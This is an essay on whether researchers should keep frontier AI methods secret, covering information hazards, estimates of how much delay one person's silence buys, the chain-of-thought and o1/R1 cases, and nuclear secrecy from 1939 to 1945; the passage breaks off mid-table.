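# Secrecy about frontier AI methods: whether silence is a rational norm, and what it costs

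## What is kept secret, and what the virtue of silence asks

Secrecy about AI methods means withholding ideas, results or plans that bear on how to build very capable AI. This includes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the methods that produce them. It also includes superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Companies routinely guard such knowledge from their rivals. Some researchers guard it because they think superintelligence could end in disaster and do not want to bring it closer.

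Suppose a researcher comes to believe that two published techniques, combined in a way nobody has tried at scale, would produce superintelligence. She has to decide what to say, though she could be wrong and cannot easily find out without telling someone.

One name for keeping quiet in such a case is the virtue of silence. The phrase comes from *The Virtue of Silence* (2013), an essay by the physician and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. The essay is about a doctor and does not discuss AI.

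### The doctor's dilemma

In the spring of 2013 a doctor wrote to the ethics column of the New York Times about a patient who blamed persistent headaches on the strain of knowing that an innocent man was in prison for the patient's crime. *"The Ethicist" and the Doctor* (Ethics Alarms, 2013) highlighted that the doctor had promised confidentiality before hearing the confession. The columnist, Chuck Klosterman, thought the doctor could go to the police. *Tough Advice to Swallow from the NYT Ethicist* (Fernandez Lynch, 2013) granted that the confession was not a medical one but argued that the trust between doctors and patients still counted. The blogger Leah Libresco said the doctor should not go to the police. If doctors break confidences, patients will come to expect it and stop mentioning the drug use or gay sex that their doctors need to know about.

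Alexander took Libresco's premise and asked how such an expectation actually forms. Somebody has to hear of the breach and pass it on, until the story reaches a patient who then decides to say nothing. Hardly anyone reads the records of the local court. Thousands read the Times, and they had now learned that doctors think about breaking confidences and that an ethics columnist approves. That harm was done whichever way the doctor finally chose. So the larger question, for Alexander, was whether anyone should have debated the dilemma in a newspaper at all. (A reader objected that a defence lawyer would have made a great deal of the breach and the press would have followed. Alexander replied that he could not recall a medical confidentiality case ever making the national news.)

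Alexander argued more generally that people who practise the other virtues get praised, or at least attacked by people whose attacks are gratifying. Silence brings neither, because nobody knows there was a choice. He wrote that he had several better examples but had to leave them all out.

A reader noticed that people can seek credit for this virtue by announcing that they had planned to write about something and held back. This is a real temptation for an AI researcher. If she tells people that she has the answer but won't share it, she gets the credit she is supposed to give up by staying silent, and she also reveals that there is something to find.

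Alexander called such silence "supererogatory", the philosophers' word for acts that are good to do but not wrong to omit. He did not want to make it a moral law. Demands for silence tend to backfire by drawing attention to what they try to suppress (the Streisand effect), and a ban on a topic soon becomes a ban on mentioning the ban. He asked little more than that someone who cares a great deal about medical trust think a bit before writing to the Times, and he admitted that he had failed at this himself by publishing the essay.

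### How the idea reached AI

Ten years later, users of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, applied the idea to AI. On 1 April 2023 Nate Soares posted *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023). He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had itself adopted a default of not publishing its research. He thought that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had led the hype about general AI from about 2013 to 2016 and had since deliberately kept a lower profile, probably also leaving some research unpublished. He wanted to applaud this change, which is easy to miss. A reader replied that the forum had no tag for the virtue of silence, and that perhaps it was time to make one.

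LessWrong has a *Virtue of Silence* tag. Ben Pace, who last edited the tag's page that same day, quoted Alexander's lines about praise there and added that a long list of posts would appear below, except that "the posts were (wisely) not written". Two posts carry the tag, one by Alexander and one by Soares.

Readers disagreed about whether DeepMind had done anything to applaud. One was certain that the laboratory had gone quiet about AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft, because the program had not quite succeeded. Another thought the laboratory was failing. A third pointed out that DeepMind had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-3 within a year and then said nothing for another year, which looks like restraint. Soares called his own reading a guess. As Alexander remarked, nobody sees silence, so an outsider who wants to reward restraint cannot tell whether a quiet laboratory is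 withholding results or has none to show.

The analogy with the doctor is also looser than the shared name suggests. Readers of the Times could not do anything with what they learned. The harm came from a change in what they expected of doctors, and it was serious only because thousands of people read the story. A method for building superintelligence is dangerous because a reader could use it, and one reader with enough computing power might be enough. The doctor could have asked a trusted friend for advice while barely harming trust in medicine, but confiding in a friend is riskier for the researcher, because that friend may work at a laboratory.

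### Information hazards and exfohazards

The general term for this kind of danger, "information hazard", is older than the essay. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover both the genome of a lethal virus and the result of a football match that somebody is hoping to watch later.

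Several of Bostrom's distinctions among information hazards bear on AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already published, but pointing to them helps someone who would otherwise have to search through many possible ways of doing harm. Bostrom warned that hiding an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is worth having.

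None of this shows that one should hide anything. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the risk.

Bostrom's term covers both knowledge that hurts the person who has it and knowledge that hurts everybody else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wanted a separate word for the latter. His *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) gives the example of a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would do the average person no harm, and they could even profit by selling it, but society would much rather nobody knew it than everybody did. After considering "sociohazard" and a reader's "outfohazard", Yudkowsky chose *exfohazard* for information that is safe for its holder to know but dangerous once others have it. The word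 has seen modest use. Thane Ruthenis put it in the titles of two posts that appear on LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page, while one reader of Yudkowsky's proposal replied that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in the broad sense and should keep it.

If the researcher is right about her two techniques, her knowledge is an exfohazard. It does not threaten her in particular, and she could probably use it to get a very good job. She therefore has to give something up to stay silent, unlike someone who keeps quiet about the ending of a novel.

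### Five things a person can withhold

So far "it" has meant anything the researcher might keep to herself, which covers at least five separate things. Suppose she has tried her combination on a small model and got a promising result, and that her employer has an unreleased model built by ordinary methods.

| What she could withhold | In her case |
| --- | --- |
| An ingredient: a method, idea or combination of known techniques that advanced AI needs, though few people yet know it | Which two techniques, and how to join them |
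| Evidence that it works | The result of her small trial |
| How capable a system already is | What her employer's unreleased model can do |
| Her timelines: her probability distribution over when AI of a stated level will arrive | An even chance of superintelligence within four years |
| Her strategy | Her plan to resign and press for legal limits |

The case for silence is strongest for the ingredient. Both techniques are already published, so her only contribution is the idea of pairing them, which she could reveal in a sentence. The pairing is both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Even *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, a post attacking LessWrong's reluctance to discuss anything that might advance AI, makes an exception for the design of a "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The drawback of hiding the idea is that nobody can tell her if it is wrong.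 If it is, a colleague might have shown her so in an afternoon, and she would have given away nothing of value.

Evidence works differently. Without her trial result, the pairing is one speculation among hundreds, and a laboratory has little reason to spend money on it. With the result, it becomes a project. She might therefore do less harm by mentioning the idea in a list of ten guesses than by publishing the result and leaving the idea out. Say there are 200 known techniques worth considering. If she announces only that some pair of them works, a rival has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs to look through, which is a lot, but far fewer than all the ideas nobody has had yet. If she lets slip one of the two, 199 remain. (The pairs are not equally plausible, so an expert would need to try fewer, and there may be many ways to join each, which pushes the other way.)

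There is a serious argument that publishing what existing language models can and cannot do is safer than keeping it secret. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped set up a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, made this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to AI largely according to what they believe it can do. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good feel for their models, he reasoned, so published measurements mostly inform everyone else. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from faster progress, and called that a wild guess.

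Christiano supposed that speeding up AI agents by a day now uses up easy improvements and so slows later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought that a day of extra time later, when systems are powerful and researchers can study the real dangers, is worth roughly two days now. With those figures, the later gain offsets the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1), but with an estimate of zero, nothing offsets it.

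A reader can accept this argument and still want the researcher to keep her ingredient secret. It depends on the leading developers already knowing what their models can do, and they do not know her pair of techniques. However, Christiano's proposal did include some details of how testers build their agents, where these are hard to separate from the test results.

Hiding capabilities also gets harder once the public can use a system. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters what would reduce the risk of speeding up the AI race, and they named delaying the release another six months and publicizing it more quietly. But OpenAI added that quieter publicity may do little when people can try a new ability for themselves. A reader made the same point in reply to Soares.

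Her timelines contain no method. "An even chance within four years" might lead a government to prepare or an investor to hurry without revealing how she got the number. Her *reasons* for the number, however, include the ingredient. She can give the number without them, but then other people have little to judge it by. Even the number alone can reveal something if she moves from twenty years to four in the month after finishing a project whose topic her colleagues know.

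The exfohazard argument gives the researcher no reason to hide her strategy of resigning and lobbying, since knowing it helps nobody build anything (unless the law she wants would have to name the two techniques). She may have tactical reasons for silence, such as not warning opponents. *Contra Alexander on the Virtue of Silence*, a reply to the 2013 essay, uses the doctor example to object to this kind of silence. The patient believes that confidentiality has no exceptions, while the doctor privately believes that it has some. If the doctor keeps quiet about the difference, the patient may incriminate himself under rules that only the doctor knows. Where gay sex carries the death penalty, a public debate among doctors about whether to report it could save patients' lives by warning them. Likewise, if the researcher promises her employer confidentiality but privately intends to go to the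 government in an emergency, her colleagues are relying on a stricter promise than the one she means to keep. One commenter on the reply suggested that the doctor could argue in public for a written exception to the rule, instead of asking in public whether to break it.

### Motives, and two questions

People may keep a method secret because its spread would endanger others, which is protective secrecy, or because it would help competitors, which is commercial secrecy. Bostrom's typology covers both concerns. A firm that fears losing its methods to a rival faces an intellectual property hazard, while a development hazard is the danger that progress itself brings, whoever makes it. He noted that one technology can pose both kinds of risk. A listener can't tell the motive from a refusal alone, as when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declined in an interview to discuss one of his ideas.

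Whatever her motive, a researcher deciding whether to stay silent now about a particular thing has to consider who would hear her and what they would do with it. Whether silence is a good rule for everyone in her position, including those who are mistaken about what they know, is a separate question. Alexander admired people who keep quiet but did not want to enforce silence. Bostrom thought the strongest reason for refusing to restrict information at all might be that norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and that each convenient exception weakens them.

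## How much time one researcher's silence buys

If the researcher with the two techniques says nothing, somebody else will probably pair them later, so her silence can at most delay the discovery. People who fear superintelligence disagree about how long that delay usually is. Some think it can be years, and others think it is close to nothing.

### The case for saying nothing

Tamsin Leake works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what is good for people. In a 2024 post, Leake made an uncompromising case that others should stop publishing research and ideas about AI.

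Leake's first premise is that an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence. Alignment therefore needs more time, and more of its steps must be done in sequence. The outcome depends on which project finishes first, so an idea that speeds up both equally doesn't help.

The usual objection to silence is that working out how to align AI requires thinking about AI, and people think badly when they can't discuss their ideas. One reader added that extra time is only useful if somebody uses it. If everyone worried about the risk stopped publishing, much less would get done in the time they gained. Leake granted that the work would be harder but did not think it would be impossible.

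The second premise is that far more people, with far more money, work on capabilities (making AI more powerful) than on alignment, so they are the main audience for anything public. But the same ratio can also support the case for publishing. Say capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one. A reader pointed out that if all the safety researchers switched to capabilities full time, and were just as good at it, they would speed it up by about a tenth. Their accidental contribution must be much smaller. If they stopped publishing and this slowed their own field by half, they would lose a lot of safety progress in exchange for a very small slowdown in capabilities.

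Leake's counterexample was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI used it to turn an odd text predictor into a product. Paul Christiano thought that RLHF had mattered little to the pace of AI so far and that others would have developed it anyway. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by staff of the alignment start-up Conjecture, quotes him and disagrees. It argues that a field finds its obvious ideas quickly only when many informed people are competing to find them, and that machine learning had few such people before ChatGPT.

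Third, Leake thinks harmful ideas are hard to recognise in advance, because almost any insight about AI might turn out to help capabilities. Even ideas that are already public can be attention hazards. If a ship has 85% sailed, Leake wrote, there is no need to bring it to 87%. Leake advised people who struggle to keep ideas private to stop thinking about AI and perhaps take up a computer game.

Several readers with experience in machine learning thought this overrated ideas. There are already far too many ideas, and laboratories lack knowledge of which ones work. Batch normalisation and Adam, two standard tools for training neural networks, arguably work for different reasons than people first gave, while a lot of clever research on Bayesian neural networks led nowhere. A researcher has to test whether her idea improves models to learn whether it is good, and she will almost certainly notice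 that this is capabilities research.

I find this convincing for small improvements to existing methods, but less so for a new paradigm.

 

Another reader compared today's models to aeroplanes and a future paradigm to rockets. The first rocket parts don't fly. Likewise, a partial theory of how the brain learns could be a step towards superintelligence and still fail every benchmark.

Leake also said that the direction of an effect matters but its size hardly does. As one reader replied, someone who won't accept any contribution to capabilities can't discuss AI with other people. When pressed, Leake agreed that people should weigh costs against benefits, but complained that they were doing it wrong or not doing it at all.

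### Doing the sum

The quantity that matters is the counterfactual delay: how much later others learn or use the idea because she withheld it. Her expected benefit from silence is roughly

The expected value of one researcher's silence is the probability that the idea is right, multiplied by the probability that no laboratory already has it, the expected delay until someone else finds it, the share of that delay that reaches the final outcome, and the value of the delay.

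The third term depends on how many other people might find the idea. If there are *N* of them, each with a yearly chance *p* and working independently, the average wait is about 1/(*N* × *p*) years. Twenty people with a 5% chance each give one year. Two hundred give a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. (These are averages. With twenty people there is still a 13% chance that nobody has found it after two years.)

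Suppose she thinks her idea has a 20% chance of being right and, if right, a 50% chance of being unknown to every laboratory. The chance that both are true is then 10%. If half of any delay carries through to the final outcome, her expected delay falls from a year to about 18 days, or from five weeks to about 2 days.

The table keeps the two 50% figures and varies the others.

| Others who might find it | Time gained if the idea is 20% likely to be right | Time gained if it is 80% likely |
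| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 days | 1 week |
| 20 | 18 days | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years |

The number of rivals matters most here. Raising all three of the other terms to 100% would increase her result only twentyfold, whereas going from 200 rivals to 2 increases it a hundredfold. But a lower chance of being right can shrink the result by any factor. Someone who puts that chance at 20% when it is really one in a thousand has overstated the benefit two hundredfold.

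She won't know how many rivals are close to the same idea, and it is a mistake to put her best guess into the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 200 people are close and a 10% chance that only 2 are. The average is about 180 people, and using that number gives an expected delay of 2 days from her silence. But the average delay across the two cases is more than a year before discounting, nearly all of it from the unlikely case, and using that figure gives 20 days. This is a good argument for silence, but an idea that hardly anyone else is near is more likely to be wrong. If she cuts its chance of being right to 2% in the unlikely case, the 20 days fall to between 3 and 4.

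There may also be other routes to superintelligence. If any of three ingredients, hers included, would do equally well and all are equally easy to find, the wait falls to a third. And if others would take ten years to find her idea but somebody will build superintelligence without it in four, her silence delays superintelligence by at most four years.

The value of an 18-day delay depends on what people do with the time. If 1,000 people are working on making AI safe, 18 more days give them about 50 person-years of work, and 2 more days give them about 5. Suppose publishing the idea would have made them 1% more productive for a year, a gain of 10 person-years. She should then stay silent if she has twenty rivals, when silence delays the idea by 18 days, and publish if she has two hundred, when the delay is only 2. These figures are invented, but a small delay for the whole world can outweigh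 a fairly large benefit to one field.

### How much of the delay survives

The 50% share is the least certain of these numbers. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that this share is easy to underestimate, because AI progress compounds and a small early push can bring disaster much closer. Its graph shows two exponential curves, and the one that starts slightly higher reaches the dangerous level years earlier.

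Critics commenting on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* pointed out that the "small" push in its graph equalled a third to a half of all the time remaining. One of them explained that if growth is exponential and somebody moves the field forward by a year, it reaches every later milestone a year early, and compounding does not increase that lead.

The share can even be zero. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and her idea would double it once more. If laboratories learn the idea in a year instead of today, they gain the same extra doubling then, and from that day on they are where they would have been anyway. Her silence delays superintelligence only if it would otherwise have arrived during that year.

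At the other extreme, her idea is the last missing ingredient, or everyone has to learn it before they can start on the next step, so delaying it delays the field's progress by the same amount. The Conjecture staff also considered investment, because better models attract money that pays for more progress. In their example, a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion, which grows by 20% a year. After ten years that is about $12.4 billion, or $10.3 billion if the discovery comes a year later. One critic thought dollars were an odd measure and preferred to ask how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

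### If it is that simple, who else has it?

Leake's post led to an argument about selection effects. One side said that if superintelligence needs only a simple change to the best public methods, many people will already have thought of it. On this view, deep learning advances smoothly through better hardware and a huge number of small innovations. Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was in this view a modest and fairly predictable step.

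The reply was that silence can be worthwhile even if other researchers have had the same idea, as long as some laboratories have missed it or are not sure of it. "OpenAI may or may not have realised that already" is therefore a good reason to keep quiet. If individual ideas never matter, silence is useless, but publishing capabilities ideas is pointless too.

Suppose a researcher is 20% confident in an idea, keeps it to herself for six months, and hears of nobody else finding it. If she has twenty rivals, her confidence should fall to 13%, because somebody might well have found the idea by now if it were right. If she has two hundred, it should fall below 0.2%. One alignment researcher proposed a similar rule of thumb: after six months and a proper search of the literature, anyone who is not a genius should suspect that there is a reason nobody has published the idea.

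If a researcher hears nothing about her idea for six months, that is evidence that no laboratory has it only if she would have heard about a laboratory that did. When laboratories keep their best methods secret, one of them may already have the idea and be using it. She should then lower her estimate that no laboratory has it, which reduces the expected benefit of her silence.

Waiting can still be the sensible choice if she loses little by it. Another researcher suggested that when an idea is likely to come out anyway before superintelligence arrives, one can keep it private and work on something else until somebody publishes it. This also saves effort if the idea is wrong.

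### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting is a real example of a simple ingredient that most of the field overlooked. A user asks a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. This requires no new code or access to the model's internals, and it often improves the answers a lot.

The dates do not fit very well with one version of the story, in which Conjecture had the idea for chain-of-thought and sat on it for a month or two while several other people came up with it independently and wrote papers. Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) gives March 2022 as the company's founding date and does not mention chain-of-thought. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the technique famous came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI published in May 2020. So the technique was public before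 Conjecture existed. Its founders may have known about it earlier, since they had already been planning the company for some time and one of them had led EleutherAI, an open-source group that held back some of its discoveries.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture's staff wrote that the technique stayed for a few years within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. They did not claim to have discovered it themselves. *How AI is learning to think in secret* also credits users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, with discovering it first, then lists academic papers from 2021 and 2022. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) omits 4chan and credits three separate papers from those two years. If the game's players were using GPT-3, their head start was at most about a year and a half, not "a few years".

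The staff thought this gap had "drastically slowed down progress". They said that once the technique was public, laboratories began training models to use it, and the more impressive results attracted more money. A sceptic replied that people inside laboratories had often discussed the idea, that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

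Nobody can test the sceptic's account by rerunning those years, but it explains why several groups found the method at nearly the same time. On that account, the chance of finding an idea was low while the models were weak and jumped when they improved, whereas the formula assumes a steady 5% a year. Silence just before such a jump would have delayed the idea very little. Still, 19 months is a long time for a method that, as one commenter put it, any schoolteacher could have suggested, so the field was clearly inefficient even with no one keeping the method secret.

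### Who is speaking

If players on a message board did find it first, their discovery was public and the laboratories mostly ignored it. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the researcher speaks and people don't act on what she says.

One person's silence usually buys little time. One researcher argued that someone has probably already proposed the next paradigm, whatever it turns out to be, and is being ignored because the idea hasn't worked yet or sounds implausible. A random person who says "the answer is X" does no harm even if X is right. The same claim can do harm in a keynote at a major conference, or when it comes from someone who funds research or publishes code that others can run immediately.

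The estimate should also be multiplied by the probability that a laboratory acts on what the researcher writes. If there is a 1% chance that any laboratory acts on an unknown blogger's post, the 18 days become about 4 hours. If a famous researcher has an even chance of being taken seriously, they become 9 days. A convincing trial result would make the blogger's chance much higher.

When an organisation has a reputation, outsiders can learn something just from knowing which methods interest it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers new methods for training networks faster. It also covers letting outsiders know that Conjecture is using, or would like to use, a method somebody else has already published, even though this would only tell them which paper to read.

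### Transistors and information theory

Older discoveries give some idea of when rivals are close. The discussion under *The problem with infohazards as a concept* compares two inventions from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

The first example is the transistor. At Bell Labs, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built one kind, and William Shockley soon designed another. The group worried throughout that someone else would patent it first. One of the university semiconductor laboratories, such as Purdue's, might well have made a similar device, so silence from Bell Labs would probably not have delayed the transistor for long.

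The second is Claude Shannon's theory of information. Before Shannon, engineers mostly assumed that different kinds of messages needed different kinds of equipment. Shannon showed that any channel has a capacity, measurable in bits, and can carry any kind of message almost without error if the message's information content stays below that capacity. The commenter who raised this case found no sign that anyone else was close to the central results. He thought this was because everyone working on the transistor knew there was a problem to solve, while hardly anyone had noticed that there was a problem about information.

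Others disputed the example. Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, when Shannon was 12. They also argued that engineers had little use for error-correcting codes until digital computers appeared in the 1940s, and would then have worked them out by hand. One sceptic asked for any practical task that would have taken at least five years longer without Shannon. The best answer he got was that Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, produced the first efficient code within a few years of the theory. Shannon may have influenced Hamming, or both men may just have been working where the problem had come up.

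The distinction is still useful to the researcher. If her pairing solves a problem every laboratory is working on, such as making models reason better or training them more cheaply, she should assume she has a couple of hundred rivals. If it answers a question almost nobody is asking, she may have only two, and she should question more carefully whether it is right. The size of the improvement also matters. Beren Millidge, whose essay prompted that discussion, thinks alignment researchers keep far too much secret, but he says that, in general, nobody should share a completely new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold.

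### Secrets already in use

A method is harder to keep secret once a laboratory builds a product with it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published both the trained model and a paper explaining its training method.

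That took 130 days. In the formula, this corresponds to about 56 rivals with a 5% yearly chance each, but a single case is weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have started before September. OpenAI had also announced that the approach worked and that it relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so an unannounced method might have stayed secret longer.

Rivals can also copy an ability without discovering the method behind it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. A company that sells access to its best model can hide some of the model's reasoning and watch for suspicious customers, but it has to let customers see the answers. Distillation reduces how far behind a rival is in the meantime, but it doesn't reveal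 the method, so it may not help the rival make the next advance.

Secrets also leave with staff who change jobs. Conjecture calculated that if 30 people share a set of secrets and each is 99% likely to keep them, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. That chance falls to 21% if each person is 95% likely to keep them, and to 4% at 90%. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, 30 people add about 0.3 leaks a year to the one discovery a year expected from twenty outside rivals. The average wait before a secret gets out then drops from twelve months to about nine.

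None of this affects an idea that one person has never mentioned or tried. A successful trial could make her silence four times as valuable, but it would also leave code and results on her employer's computers, where her colleagues could find them.

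## What secrecy in nuclear physics achieved, 1939 to 1945

Defenders of silence about AI often cite the physicists who tried to keep uranium research from Hitler's Germany. In 2019 the LessWrong user Vaniver argued that secrecy about whether nuclear weapons were possible had made sense, because scientists had private information on the question, if only hunches from their own experience, and discussing it openly would have had downsides. Vaniver saw the same danger for someone who expects powerful AI soon because technology X and technology Y might fit together neatly. The researcher with her two techniques is in almost exactly that position.

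### Szilard asks for silence

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists soon called fission. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Physicists first had to find out how many neutrons, if any, each fission released.

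The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unenthusiastic. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that there was no good reason at the time to think Szilard's chain reaction would work, because it needed a nuclear process that nobody had yet seen.

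After the discovery of fission, Szilard sent word in January 1939 to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University that work on it should stay secret. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real.

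On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could look for neutrons from fission. He said that some physicists in America were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy, according to French archives cited in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). No cable had come by mid-March, when the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

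The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi now saw no point in waiting. Szilard disagreed, because the crucial number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, since the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, and so did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but agreed to cooperate.

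### Joliot publishes

Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, because that group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after a fission. Szilard cabled back that these were harmless, but Joliot answered that he still wanted to publish.

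Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team also wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if somebody else published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the pact, and the team might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that privately circulated papers could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. On 19 April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question to be effective.

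At Columbia the decision fell to George Pegram, the head of physics, who also chose to publish. Szilard later heard that this was partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, and had concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, who had promised to keep quiet.

The French team's next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, two sets of scientists independently wrote to the authorities. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began his own experiments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, says that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart says only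 that it prompted officially supported research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Weart's version fits the dates better, since even the American effort did not aim to build bombs until 1942.

Silence in Paris may not have delayed Germany much. German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. The German army also had more than one informant. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* names Paul Harteck, the army's consultant on explosives, and a little later Nikolaus Riehl, a former student of the discoverers who worked for a firm that traded in uranium. Soviet physicists made their own measurement, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the project fell far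 behind for other reasons.

Silence might have slowed the Allies as well. In 1941, when American officials thought an atomic bomb too difficult to be worth the effort, a British committee under Thomson reported that one was feasible. Wellerstein considers that report the real turning point in the American programme.

### The American censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard wrote to Joliot again in April 1940. He said he had heard that Germany was suppressing uranium papers and continuing the work in secret, which gave him a new argument against publishing.

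By then Szilard had finished a paper with detailed calculations for a reactor, and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. He and Albert Einstein warned the White House that it would be published unless the government asked him to hold it back and took some action on uranium. The government called a meeting. Its organiser at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the matter was secret, even though they had produced the figures.

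In May Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard about a paper Turner had written. Turner had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which should also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Weart thinks this was fortunate, because Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. But on 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without noticing its connection with fission. A reader in Berlin who knew about chain reactions could have worked out the rest.

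Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, and the government had no part in it.

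This was largely Szilard's scheme of 1939. It worked the second time partly because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Breit also had the Academy's backing, and he needed agreement only from Americans, since the main European laboratories in the war were already keeping quiet. Young physicists lost less by complying because they kept their claim to priority. Szilard had also suggested paying them something for the sacrifice.

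### Did the graphite secret matter?

A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water does this very well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, but nobody knew in 1939 whether it absorbed too many neutrons.

In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard and the measurement stayed unpublished. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never got enough of it. Weart wrote that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

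Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime results with modern data. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how readily a material absorbs neutrons, so lower is better.

| Material | Wartime value | Modern correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens graphite, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
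| Speer graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Graphite for the first reactor, United States, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941), 4.9 (Chicago, 1942) | 3.2 |

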